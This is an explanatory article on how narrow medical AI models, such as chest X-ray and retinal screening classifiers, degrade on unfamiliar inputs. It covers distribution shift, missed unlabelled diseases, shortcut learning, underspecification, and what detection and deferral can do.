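# Graceful degradation in narrow AI systems: what happens outside the training data, and what detection and deferral can do

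## Narrow models and what graceful degradation means

A narrow model is an AI system trained for one task or for a fixed list of findings. A typical example is a program that takes a chest X-ray and outputs only a pneumonia score. Such a program can match specialists on X-rays like those in its training data, but on others it can be badly wrong without any sign of this in its output, which is known as a silent failure. Engineers say a system degrades gracefully when, outside the range in which it works well, it loses performance gradually, signals the loss, or switches to a safe fallback. The opposite is brittleness, where performance collapses just outside that range.

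### One film through the model

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever and has a chest X-ray. The file is a grid of brightness values, which software shrinks to, say, 224 by 224 points, or 50,176 numbers. A neural network (a long chain of simple calculations whose settings the developers fitted to past X-rays) turns those numbers into features. The early features measure small things, such as the edge of a rib. Later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a hazy white patch low in one lung, and the final set may contain a thousand features.

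The last step multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the total is z, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 1.5 gives about 0.82. The woman's film scores 0.82. This is above the hospital's threshold of 0.5, so the system outputs "pneumonia suspected" and moves her film up the radiologist's queue. She does have pneumonia, so the system has flagged her film correctly.

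All of this is arithmetic that works on any grid of 50,176 numbers, so an X-ray of a hand or a photograph of a cat will also produce a score between 0 and 1. No score means "wrong kind of picture", and a developer who wants that output has to build it separately. People often read the score as the model's confidence, or even as a probability, but this is only safe if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers.

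### How a case can be unfamiliar

Suppose the developers used 100,000 films of standing adults from two city hospitals, a tenth of them with pneumonia. The training distribution is the range of cases those films came from, including how often each kind of case occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a case that differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. The phrase "in a way that matters" is vague, but the definition needs it because every new patient differs from earlier ones somehow. The day of the week a film was taken doesn't make it harder to read, but a child's film may well be harder because a child's heart and chest have different proportions.

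The white patch on the woman's film could instead be a tumour. If the training labels were only "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the model has no label for cancer. This is new-class shift (papers call it semantic shift), in which the input shows a condition that was not among the training labels. Neither answer is much use to her. If the patch resembles pneumonia, the score will be high, and she may go home with antibiotics. If it doesn't, "no pneumonia" is literally true, but a hurried doctor may take it to mean that the film is normal.

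In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the medical conditions are the same. For example, if the woman with pneumonia is too ill to stand, the radiographer brings a portable X-ray machine to her bed. Her heart looks larger from that angle, and the image is greyer. A scanner from another manufacturer or a different group of patients can also cause covariate shift.

If x is the image and y is the condition, the training distribution is the joint distribution p(x, y). In the textbook form of covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the chance of each condition given the image, stays the same. In new-class shift, y takes a value that isn't on the model's list. The frequency of the disease, p(y), can also change while every individual film still looks ordinary. A hospital in another country may differ from the training hospitals in all these ways at once.

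Researchers also sort OOD inputs by how hard they are to detect. The hand is far-OOD because it is easy to tell from the training cases. A tumour that resembles pneumonia is near-OOD, and is more worrying because a person glancing at the screen would catch the hand but might miss the tumour.

### Measuring the model

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Patients and doctors usually want to know how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. The table shows the same model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 1,000 patients in each of two places.

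| | Emergency department | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 10 |
| Patients without it | 900 | 990 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8% |

The model's alarms go from being right half the time to about one time in twelve, even though the model is the same in both columns and every film in the clinic may look ordinary. This is why the definition of a training distribution includes the frequencies.

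Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three films with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four films without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a film with pneumonia and a film without it. The film with pneumonia scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing.

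However, the AUROC can stay the same even when a model stops detecting disease. Suppose a new scanner produces fainter images and every score falls by half. The films with pneumonia now score 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The ranking of the films is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92, and a paper that reported only the AUROC at the new site would show no loss. But the hospital's threshold is still 0.5, so the model, which used to flag two of the three films with pneumonia, now flags none.

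These measures also miss new-class shift, but in a different way. The woman with the tumour counts as a patient without pneumonia. If the model gives her a low score, the evaluation records a correct answer and specificity rises slightly. If it gives her a high score, the evaluation counts her with the ordinary false alarms. Either way, the table has no row for "patient with something else that needed attention" unless whoever runs the evaluation adds one.

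### Three meanings of graceful degradation

The term "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant engineering, which builds systems that keep working when a part breaks. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine in cruise, it keeps flying, though lower and slower. A warning appears in the cockpit, and the crew diverts to a suitable airport. Performance falls only partway, the system signals the loss, and there is a safe fallback. These are three separate properties. Good engineering tends to supply them together, but narrow models often have one without the others.

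Three hypothetical hospitals each have their own pneumonia model, with a sensitivity of 90% on ordinary films. At the first hospital, sensitivity drops to 84% on films from a new scanner and to 75% on films from the bedside machine. The decline is gradual, but nothing on the screen changes. Out of every hundred patients with pneumonia imaged at the bedside, the model misses twenty-five, while the staff expect it to miss ten.

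The second hospital's model drops to 30% on bedside films, and it puts an "unfamiliar image" banner on nearly all of them, with its answer still showing underneath. The model is brittle, but the banner signals this. The banner's usefulness depends on whether the doctor on duty heeds it.

At the third hospital, someone in the IT department has written a rule that sends every film from the bedside machine straight to a radiologist, so the model never runs on those films. This is deferral, in which the model gives no answer and the case goes to a person, and it is the usual fallback in medicine. If 200 of every 1,000 films come from the bedside machine, the model's coverage (the share of cases it answers itself) is 80%. The model is no more robust than before, and it issues no warnings. The rule covers only the bedside machine, so the model still reads a child's film from the main scanner as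 usual.

The first hospital's model declines most gradually, but it may still do the most harm over a year because nobody there has a reason to check its outputs. A sudden, obvious failure is safer than a gradual, unnoticed one if people respond to it. Deferral can also look perfect if silent failures are the only measure, since a useless model that defers every case has none.

The engineering analogy also has a limit. When an engine fails, a component has broken, and engineers can fit a sensor to that component. When a pneumonia model is given an X-ray showing a tumour, every part of the model still works as its developers built it. Only the input is different, so there is no broken part for a sensor to detect. Medical device regulators address some of this through the intended use, meaning the patients, inputs and purpose for which they authorise a device. But excluding children from the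 intended use does not stop anyone from running the software on a child's X-ray.

### MYCIN and its unstated limits

The problem is much older than neural networks. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford developed MYCIN, a program that identified the likely causes of an infection and recommended drugs. It was an expert system, which means it applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists rather than learning from examples. According to the National Academies, its conclusions were as good as those of infectious disease specialists.

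MYCIN worked from a fixed list, much as an X-ray model does. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of its builders' book on the project, describes a list of 120 organisms for and against which the program gathered evidence. Rules linked 25 of the organisms directly to evidence, and the program reached the rest through tables or earlier laboratory cultures. An organism that wasn't on the list could not appear in the answer, whatever the evidence. The builders acknowledged this limit and advised that the method suited problems with a "closed world", meaning a bounded and reasonably small vocabulary.

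The rules did not state where they stopped applying. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described programs like MYCIN as sharply focused on a single task, with explicit knowledge that often did not include its own limitations. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases but contained no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures. So when a case departed from the pattern behind a rule, the program could not reason about the body to check whether the rule still held.

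A MYCIN rule had the same form whether it expressed a definition, a cause or a coincidence, so the program could not tell them apart. The builders' chapter includes among its examples the fact that streptomycin can cause deafness, which holds everywhere, and the observation that left-handed people had caught *E. coli* proportionally more often "at our institution", which is a chance association. A program that relied on the second would do slightly better at Stanford and worse somewhere else.

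Bobrow and colleagues had already outlined a remedy. They wanted the people who build such systems to work out the expected limits of the knowledge and the conditions under which it no longer applies. They also pointed to medicine, where doctors refer a patient to another specialist when a problem reaches the limits of what they know. MYCIN never showed how much this mattered in practice, because its builders meant to test it on hospital wards but never did. They retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978 despite the good study results. We can therefore infer little from those results about how it would have coped with the full range of patients on a ward.

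### The car with measles

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle" in a 1983 paper that *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes at length. He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they "usually do not recognize their own limitations". Douglas Lenat, who spent some forty years building a vast store of common-sense facts called Cyc in the hope of curing this brittleness, used the word a little differently. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) uses it to mean that an expert system performs well until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, and then its performance drops suddenly rather than gradually.

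They thought people have the same trouble in a milder form. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on handbook data, then on an analogy with leaking water pipes, and finally on hitting the device. Each fallback is weaker than the one before it, but it makes failure less abrupt. They acknowledged having less hard evidence for this idea than for their claim that expertise rests on specific knowledge, so they called it a hypothesis.

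The same paper contains the earliest known printing of Lenat's best-known example, in which a skin-disease program diagnoses a rusty car with measles. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote only that such a program "might decide" on measles if somebody gave it the details of an old car with rust-coloured patches. They named no program and described no test, and they offered the car as an example of how ridiculous such mistakes can look. Later tellings present the diagnosis as something that happened. Stanford Magazine's 2023 obituary, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, reports that a computer program diagnosed Lenat's own Chevy in the 1980s, and that he loved telling the story.

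Lenat tells a similar story in a talk published as *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, where MYCIN is given a broken bicycle as its patient and picks the most likely kind of meningitis. This looks like a stock joke with interchangeable details. On the printed evidence, the measles diagnosis is an illustration and should not be cited as a test result. An earlier printing may still turn up, since Lenat was publishing on related themes in 1983 and 1984, and he may well have once typed his car's symptoms into a real program for fun.

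It is still a fair illustration, because the mechanism behind it is real. Lenat and colleagues took a simple diagnostic rule (if the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has it) and replaced the words with meaningless codes. The two versions are equivalent to the program, which will accept a car as the patient unless somebody adds a rule that patients must be alive. There is no obvious point at which to stop adding such rules. Lenat and colleagues' small example produced six ways the question-and-answer rule could fail, including the patient lying, misremembering or misunderstanding the question, and they noted that a longer search would have produced more.

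The car example makes the failure look too easy to spot, because anyone can see that a car doesn't have measles. The woman with the tumour has a human chest, a real cough and a white patch in a plausible place, so "pneumonia suspected" looks like a reasonable result. She needs to know why the score was high, whether anything in the image or the model's features could have revealed the problem, and who would have looked at her X-ray if it had.

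## Diseases the model has no label for

The model could only label the woman's tumour "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" because every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) is limited to the answers its developers chose before training.

### How the answer set works

In one common design, the model calculates a total z for each label and turns the totals into shares, where a label's share is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels. Suppose the labels are pneumonia, heart failure and normal, and a film of a tumour produces totals of 2, 1 and 0. The shares are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the shares always add up to 1, the model can't answer "none of these", and it labels the tumour as pneumonia.

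In another design, each finding has its own yes-or-no score, so one film can have several findings or none. If a film shows a tumour the model has no label for, every score may be low, and the software then reports no findings, as it would for a healthy chest.

Whether a model labels an unknown disease as a known one or as negative depends a lot on which films the developers used as negative examples. If they all came from healthy people, almost any white patch was enough to tell diseased lungs from clear ones, so a new lung disease is likely to come out positive. If they came from everybody without pneumonia, including people with tumours, training lowered the scores of the tumour films, and a similar disease will probably come out negative. Both models display the same word, "negative", but it means something close to "healthy" for the first and only "not pneumonia" for the second.

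### A COVID-19 detector and 200 unfamiliar films

*COVID-19 detection and heatmap generation in chest x-ray images* (Kusakunniran, Karnjanapreechakorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of the first kind. The team developed it on 100 films from patients with COVID-19 and 100 normal films, then tested it on 42 more COVID films and 5,118 more normal ones. According to the abstract, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 98%.

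They also ran the model on 200 films of kinds that were missing from the training data. Half came from elderly patients with nothing worse than minimal scarring of the lungs or wear in the spine. The other half showed tuberculosis, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The model labelled 85% of the 200 as COVID-19. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two groups, but 85% is 170 films, so at least 70 of the 100 films from elderly patients must have been labelled COVID-19.

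When the team accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence, the model still labelled 56% of the unfamiliar films as COVID-19, and its sensitivity fell to 83%. The confidence score reflects how much more a film resembles COVID-19 than a normal chest, so it can be high even when the film is unlike anything in the training data.

The usual checks would have missed this. Specificity over all 5,318 films without COVID-19 is still about 95%, because fewer than 4% of them were of the unfamiliar kinds. The team also ran the sort of outside test that reviewers ask for, using 183 films from a different, published collection, and the model detected COVID-19 in 93% of them. But all of those films showed COVID-19, so the test couldn't measure how the model handled tuberculosis.

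Next they moved 60 of the unfamiliar films into the training set as examples of "not COVID". False alarms on the remaining 140 fell to 7%, but sensitivity fell to 73%. A version with a third label for other diseases and minor changes raised sensitivity to 80% and cut false alarms to 3%. It gave the other 20% of COVID films the third label.

This study is very small. The test included only 42 COVID films, so a rough 95% interval around the 73% runs from 59% to 85%. The network has more than 44 million adjustable settings and learned them from 180 films, with the other 20 held back to monitor training. It may also have been fragile, because after the team shrank the images to 500 by 500 pixels and retrained it, it detected none of the COVID cases. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight, but the gap between 2% false alarms on normal films and 85% on unfamiliar ones is far too large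 to be chance.

### What this does to an alarm

Suppose a hospital runs the detector on 1,000 films, 50 of them from patients with COVID-19. In the first row of the table, the other 950 are all normal. In the remaining rows, 100 of the 950 are of the unfamiliar kinds. The figures are expected averages, so some include half a film.

| | Correct alarms | False alarms, normal films | False alarms, unfamiliar kinds | Share of alarms that are right |
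|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, all others normal | 48.5 | 19 | 0 | 72% |
| Two labels, 100 of unfamiliar kinds | 48.5 | 17 | 85 | 32% |
| The same, with a 90% cut-off | 41.5 | 0 | 56 | 43% |
| Three labels | 40 | 0 | 3 | 93% |

Every row has the same number of COVID cases. The alarms go from mostly right to mostly wrong because the other patients change, and the headline sensitivity and specificity don't describe those patients.

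The figure of 100 in 950 is invented, and the real proportion may be higher. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues, 2021) used films from patients tested for COVID-19 at two Chicago hospitals in March 2020. Among patients without COVID-19, 24.9% at one hospital and 31.5% at the other had some other abnormality on the film. If a quarter of the 950 had other abnormalities, and the detector treated them as it treated the 200, only about 18% of its alarms would be right.

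The 93% in the last row also needs a caveat, because by that stage the team had trained the model on other films of the same kinds as the "unfamiliar" ones. A disease outside all three labels would raise the original problem again.

### The missed second disease

The opposite failure is easiest to see in screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for it without an eye specialist looking at the pictures before the result goes out. Staff in a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. If the pictures are good enough, the program returns one of two results. The second, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, is "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12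 months".

FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* restricts the IDx-DR program to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and warns that patients should not rely on it to detect any other disease. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the full summary, also warns that the program does not screen for glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve, often from raised pressure in the eye), although people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it. The federal regulation for this class of device, in eCFR (2022), requires every manufacturer to print a warning against using the device to screen for conditions beyond its indicated uses.

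The main trial had the same scope. Among 819 people with usable results, the program detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it. Of the people with negative results, 95.7% did not have more than mild retinopathy. But the experts who set the correct answers graded only retinopathy and the retinal swelling that goes with it, so that 95.7% could include people with glaucoma or a tumour like the woman's.

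The FDA responded that patients should still see an eye specialist every year, which is the recommended standard of care. This is reasonable for patients who go, but the agency also named better access to screening as a main benefit of the program, and people who already see a specialist every year gain least from that. The fallback is therefore weakest for the patients whom screening in primary care could help most. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) cites Danish figures in which 20% of eligible people with type 2 diabetes had never attended retinopathy screening and 30% had not attended in the past five years.

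### How much such screening leaves out

Krogh and colleagues measured the gap directly with different software, RetinaLyze, which counts red spots on the retina. Ten Danish general practices used it to screen patients, and 183 of the patients then had a full screening visit at an eye clinic. At the clinic, 96 of them (52%) had at least one finding unrelated to retinopathy.

The 52% figure makes the problem look bigger than it is. The largest group, 45 patients, had non-specific signs around the optic nerve or in the eye pressure, and another 12 had harmless moles. A single ophthalmologist recorded all these findings. The more definite diagnoses were cataract in 16 patients, dry macular degeneration (gradual damage to the centre of the retina) in 11 and glaucoma in 5, which adds up to at most 32 patients, or 17%. The clinic also measured eye pressure and sharpness of vision, so a program that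 only receives a photograph could not have made some of its findings.

*Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* reports incidental findings not specific to diabetes in photographs from 11.5% of 10,540 adequate examinations by a US telemedicine service. The most common were suspected macular degeneration (5.0%) and signs of glaucoma (2.5%). A program that looks only for retinopathy would fail to refer at most this 11.5%, since some of these patients would also have retinopathy and be referred anyway.

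Specialists don't agree on how many of these omissions matter. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy* says the main limitation of THEIA, a program tested in New Zealand's screening service, is that it can't reliably identify glaucoma and macular degeneration. But it also cites an analysis of Auckland's records, which concluded that only three other conditions were important enough to look for systematically during diabetic screening: severe hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure), blocked retinal veins and macular degeneration. Glaucoma, which the FDA singled out, is not one of them.

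THEIA also flagged three patients with blocked retinal veins as having significant retinopathy. The diagnosis was wrong, but the referral was probably right. *AI in the Shadows* (Das, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors by Medios AI, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma. In a test on 98 patients at a cancer hospital in New Delhi, the program flagged ten for diabetic retinopathy, but eight of them had leukaemic retinopathy, in which leukaemia causes similar bleeding in the retina. It also missed all five patients with optic atrophy, a wasting of the optic nerve that can be a sign of a tumour pressing on it.

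These numbers are tiny and come from a clinic that sees many unusual eye conditions, but they show why the two failures have different consequences. A patient with leukaemic retinopathy who gets a "diabetic retinopathy" result goes to a specialist, who can correct the diagnosis. A patient with optic atrophy who gets a negative result may not see anyone. The wrong label is safer than a negative result only where a positive result leads to an examination. If a hospital used the COVID-19 detector to decide who went to an isolation ward, a patient with another kind of pneumonia who was wrongly flagged could be put in a room with infected people.

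### Adding more labels

One natural remedy is to train the model to label more diseases. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms*, published in 2026, tested a retinal system called UPRETINA that covers five conditions, including macular degeneration and glaucomatous damage to the optic nerve. The system detected macular degeneration with a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%.

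Having a label for a disease doesn't guarantee that a model detects it well. In *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening*, a system with four named conditions detected 92.9% of all abnormalities in photographs from workplace health checks, but its sensitivity for glaucoma was only 53.6%. The glaucoma score therefore missed nearly half of the glaucoma cases, and a negative result may reassure patients more when they know that the system covers glaucoma than when they know it doesn't.

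Programs with longer lists of target diseases may also flag fewer patients who have some other disease. Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, ran three commercial retinopathy programs on photographs from an Australian clinic for high blood pressure. Between them, the programs flagged 29 people who did not have diabetes and so could not have had diabetic retinopathy. Two retinal specialists found some other problem worth acting on in 28 of the 29 photographs, most often hypertensive retinopathy. The program with one target disease flagged 24 of the 29 people, the program with two flagged 13, and the program with three flagged 8.

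Martin and colleagues suggest that training a model to distinguish more diseases makes it less responsive to anything else. This is plausible, since a program that has learned to separate diabetic bleeding from other changes should raise fewer alarms for those other changes. But the evidence is thin, because the three programs came from different companies and differed in much more than the number of diseases they targeted. The study also can't show how much disease the programs missed, because the specialists graded only the 29 false alarms, not the 251 photographs that all three programs had marked negative.

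### One label for anything abnormal

No list will ever cover everything that can appear on a chest X-ray. Nabulsi and colleagues, most of them at Google Health, therefore trained a model with a single output, ranging from normal to abnormal, on about 250,000 films from hospitals in five Indian cities. "Abnormal" meant at least one finding that might need follow-up, so old fractures and ordinary wear counted as normal. They removed every known case of tuberculosis from these films, which all predated COVID-19, and then tested the model on both diseases.

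The model performed very well on tuberculosis, with an AUROC of 0.95 on one set of films and 0.97 on another, but its AUROCs on COVID-19 were only 0.68 and 0.65.

Much of the difference arises because the COVID test compared the model's "abnormal" score with the result of a swab test. Some people with COVID-19 have a normal X-ray, and many of the Chicago patients without it had something else wrong with their lungs, which the model was right to flag. When the team tested the model on whether the same films showed any abnormality, the AUROC was 0.86 at both hospitals. Part of the limit comes from the X-ray itself, since radiologists who judged the films as normal or abnormal, with no other information, flagged only 55% and 53% of the COVID cases.

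Even at its most cautious setting, the model still labeled 59 of 605 patients at the second hospital "normal", and 44% of those 59 had COVID-19. A hospital in March 2020 therefore could not have relied on a "normal" result to rule out the disease.

The tuberculosis result is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because tuberculosis causes white patches and fluid around the lungs, as do many of the diseases that stayed in the training data. Nabulsi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested unseen diseases rather than unseen image features. They also used radiology reports to remove tuberculosis cases from the training data, so some unrecorded cases may have remained. They set the thresholds for each disease using 200 films from one of that disease's own collections. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but a hospital facing the first cases of a new disease would not have those films.

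The broad label also loses a lot of detail. On ordinary films from the Indian hospitals, the cautious setting cleared 30% of patients and was right about 98% of them. It flagged the other 70%, only a third of whom had anything abnormal, and did not identify the abnormality. That could help a radiologist decide which films to read first, but an emergency doctor would still not know what to treat.

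Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test in *CheXseen* by hiding diseases from a model. They used a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays and treated three conditions as "seen" (consolidation, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart) and six others, including lung lesions, fractures and collapsed lungs, as "unseen". Their models also had a "no disease" label. On X-rays where the only diseases were unseen ones, a model trained on no examples of those six separated disease from no disease with an AUROC of 0.937. A model trained on all the labels reached 0.957.

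Shi and colleagues conclude that a model may well report "no disease" when an unseen disease appears alone. This happens with some films, but the drop in AUROC from 0.957 to 0.937 is small, and the paper does not report how many films the model would wrongly clear at a working threshold. When an unseen disease appeared together with a seen one, the AUROC was 0.997.

A third model may have given the more useful result. Shi and colleagues kept the films with the six diseases in its training data and deleted only the disease names. A film showing only a fracture was still marked as not being "no disease". This model scored 0.957, the same as the one trained with every label. Developers who can't name every condition in their data can therefore get much of the benefit by keeping the films with unnamed conditions and marking them as not normal.

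Shi and colleagues also checked whether a model's features contain traces of diseases that its answer set leaves out. They trained a second, simpler classifier on the features from just before the model's final step to recognise films with an unseen disease. It reached an AUROC of about 0.87, slightly better than a classifier that used only the model's final scores (0.86). But to train it they needed 200 examinations in which radiologists had already marked the six "unseen" diseases, and the same six appeared in the test. To detect a disease that nobody has labelled yet, a hospital would need a method that works from familiar cases alone.

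## Known conditions in unfamiliar data

A model can also fail on a disease it does have a label for. For example, a new X-ray machine that produces fainter images can lower the scores of patients with pneumonia below the hospital's threshold.

*Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, lists many other changes that can make a model less accurate. Some happen within a single hospital as it updates its software or adopts new treatments, so a model can receive unfamiliar inputs even if it stays at the same hospital.

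The damage can be much worse if the model never relied on signs of the disease. In shortcut learning, a model learns a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the disease. It looks accurate until it is used on patients in whom the pattern no longer predicts the disease.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 films

In 2020 several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models in the same way to find out what such models learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

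Like the earlier teams, DeGrave and colleagues took their COVID-19 films from one source and their other films from another. The positive films came from a collection of 408 images that volunteers and researchers had found in journal figures and on websites, and the negative films came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering or the way patients stood, predicted the label, so a model could do very well without using the lungs at all.

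The models performed well on new films from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain.

The team expected the Spanish films to make better training data, because one research group had published both the positive and negative films and all of them came from the same region. But models trained on the Spanish films also did well on other films from the same dataset and poorly on the first dataset. The negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the positive and negative films covered different periods. These differences may have created new shortcuts.

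DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. A large network might be especially prone to shortcuts, so they tried two simpler models, which did no better at the new site. The disease might also have looked different in the two datasets. Journals tend to publish X-rays with clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The team therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, but the drop remained.

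### How the team found the shortcuts

The team first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each point in an image contributes to the model's score. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left and right, or arrows added for publication. Others highlighted the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't normally use to assess COVID-19.

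Next, they trained a separate set of networks to redraw negative films to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. Negative films redrawn as positive had hazier lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, so networks can learn such signs from these data. But the redrawing also changed the letters and the image borders.

Neither method proves that a letter changes the diagnosis, so the team cut the letter markers out of one positive and one negative film and swapped them. The negative film's total (the z that the model converts into a score) rose by 13.85. An increase that large would raise the score of a film with a total of −7 from about 0.001 to about 0.999. The positive film's total fell by 5.63.

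Any edit might change a model's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative film's total by more than swapping the marker did, and none lowered the positive film's total by more. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive films, raised the total by 6.57.

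These figures come from individual films, so they don't measure the average effect of a marker. The team also tested its own copies of the models in the earlier papers, not the originals. Even so, the swaps are strong evidence that the copies responded to features unrelated to COVID-19.

### Shortcuts that work at both hospitals

Testing a model at another hospital is the usual check for this problem, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Suppose male patients at both hospitals are more likely than female patients to have COVID-19. A model that can recognise a man's chest could then score above chance at detecting COVID-19 at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in X-rays from another source.

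The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They reasoned that half of the performance had disappeared at the new site and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also worked there. This assumes that shortcuts explain the whole drop. Some of the drop could have occurred because real signs look different on other equipment, so the exact share of performance that came from real signs is uncertain.

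More data won't necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out. Extra films from the same two sources have the same markers. The better remedy is to collect positive and negative films in the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each look for one shortcut in a dataset. The models detected that sharpness and contrast separated the positive films from the negative ones in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They detected neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but a dataset can pass those two checks and still have telltale letters or postures.

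Shortcuts can also arise in data from a single hospital with no stray markings. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues imaged the same prostate tissue as ordinary stained slides and with infrared light, which records much more about the tissue's chemistry. They trained the same kind of network on each set of images to find tumours, then tested both networks on new patients. The AUROC was 0.91 for the stained slides but only 0.83 for the infrared images.

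The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When the team used software to convert them into imitation stained slides, a network trained on the results reached 0.89. The original infrared network had mostly ignored the shape of the tissue. When the team averaged each infrared image into a single set of chemical readings, which removed the picture entirely, and retrained the network, its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same averaging lowered the accuracy of the network for stained slides by more than 20 points. If the team had tested only the infrared network, its 76% accuracy might have looked acceptable, and nobody would have known how little of the image it used.

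### Identical training, different failures

Even someone who knows the training data well can't always predict which pattern a model will use. Suppose every training film with a white patch also has a certain style of letter marker, and no other film has that marker. A simple model adds one weight if it finds the patch and another if it finds the marker, then subtracts 2 to get its score. Any two weights that add up to 4 fit these films equally well. The table shows the scores from three such models.

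| Film | Patch 4, marker 0 | Patch 0, marker 4 | Patch 2, marker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and marker | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Patch only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Marker only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The training hospitals produce only the films in the top two rows. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning cases from the same sources as the training data but not used in training. These models would all perform the same on any such test. At a hospital without the marker, one of them would still detect pneumonia and another would miss every case.

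D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the developers get may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines such things as the model's starting weights.

Some shortcuts don't depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the ink carried real information. Any model that made the best use of those training photographs would rely on it. With underspecification, by contrast, a model that uses the right features could do just as well on the held-out data, but the developers have no guarantee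 of getting that model.

To see how much the random seed matters in medicine, the team trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The team then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

The ten AUROCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and smaller samples produce noisier results. The team allowed for this and still found a difference in spread that chance would produce less than 1% of the time (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The same score could therefore mean a different level of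 risk in each model, and the difference would be visible only in photographs from the new camera.

A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy on one skin type varied between models more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the team compared four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. The team described these results as exploratory.

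In a larger test, fifty copies of a standard image classifier, again differing only in their seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

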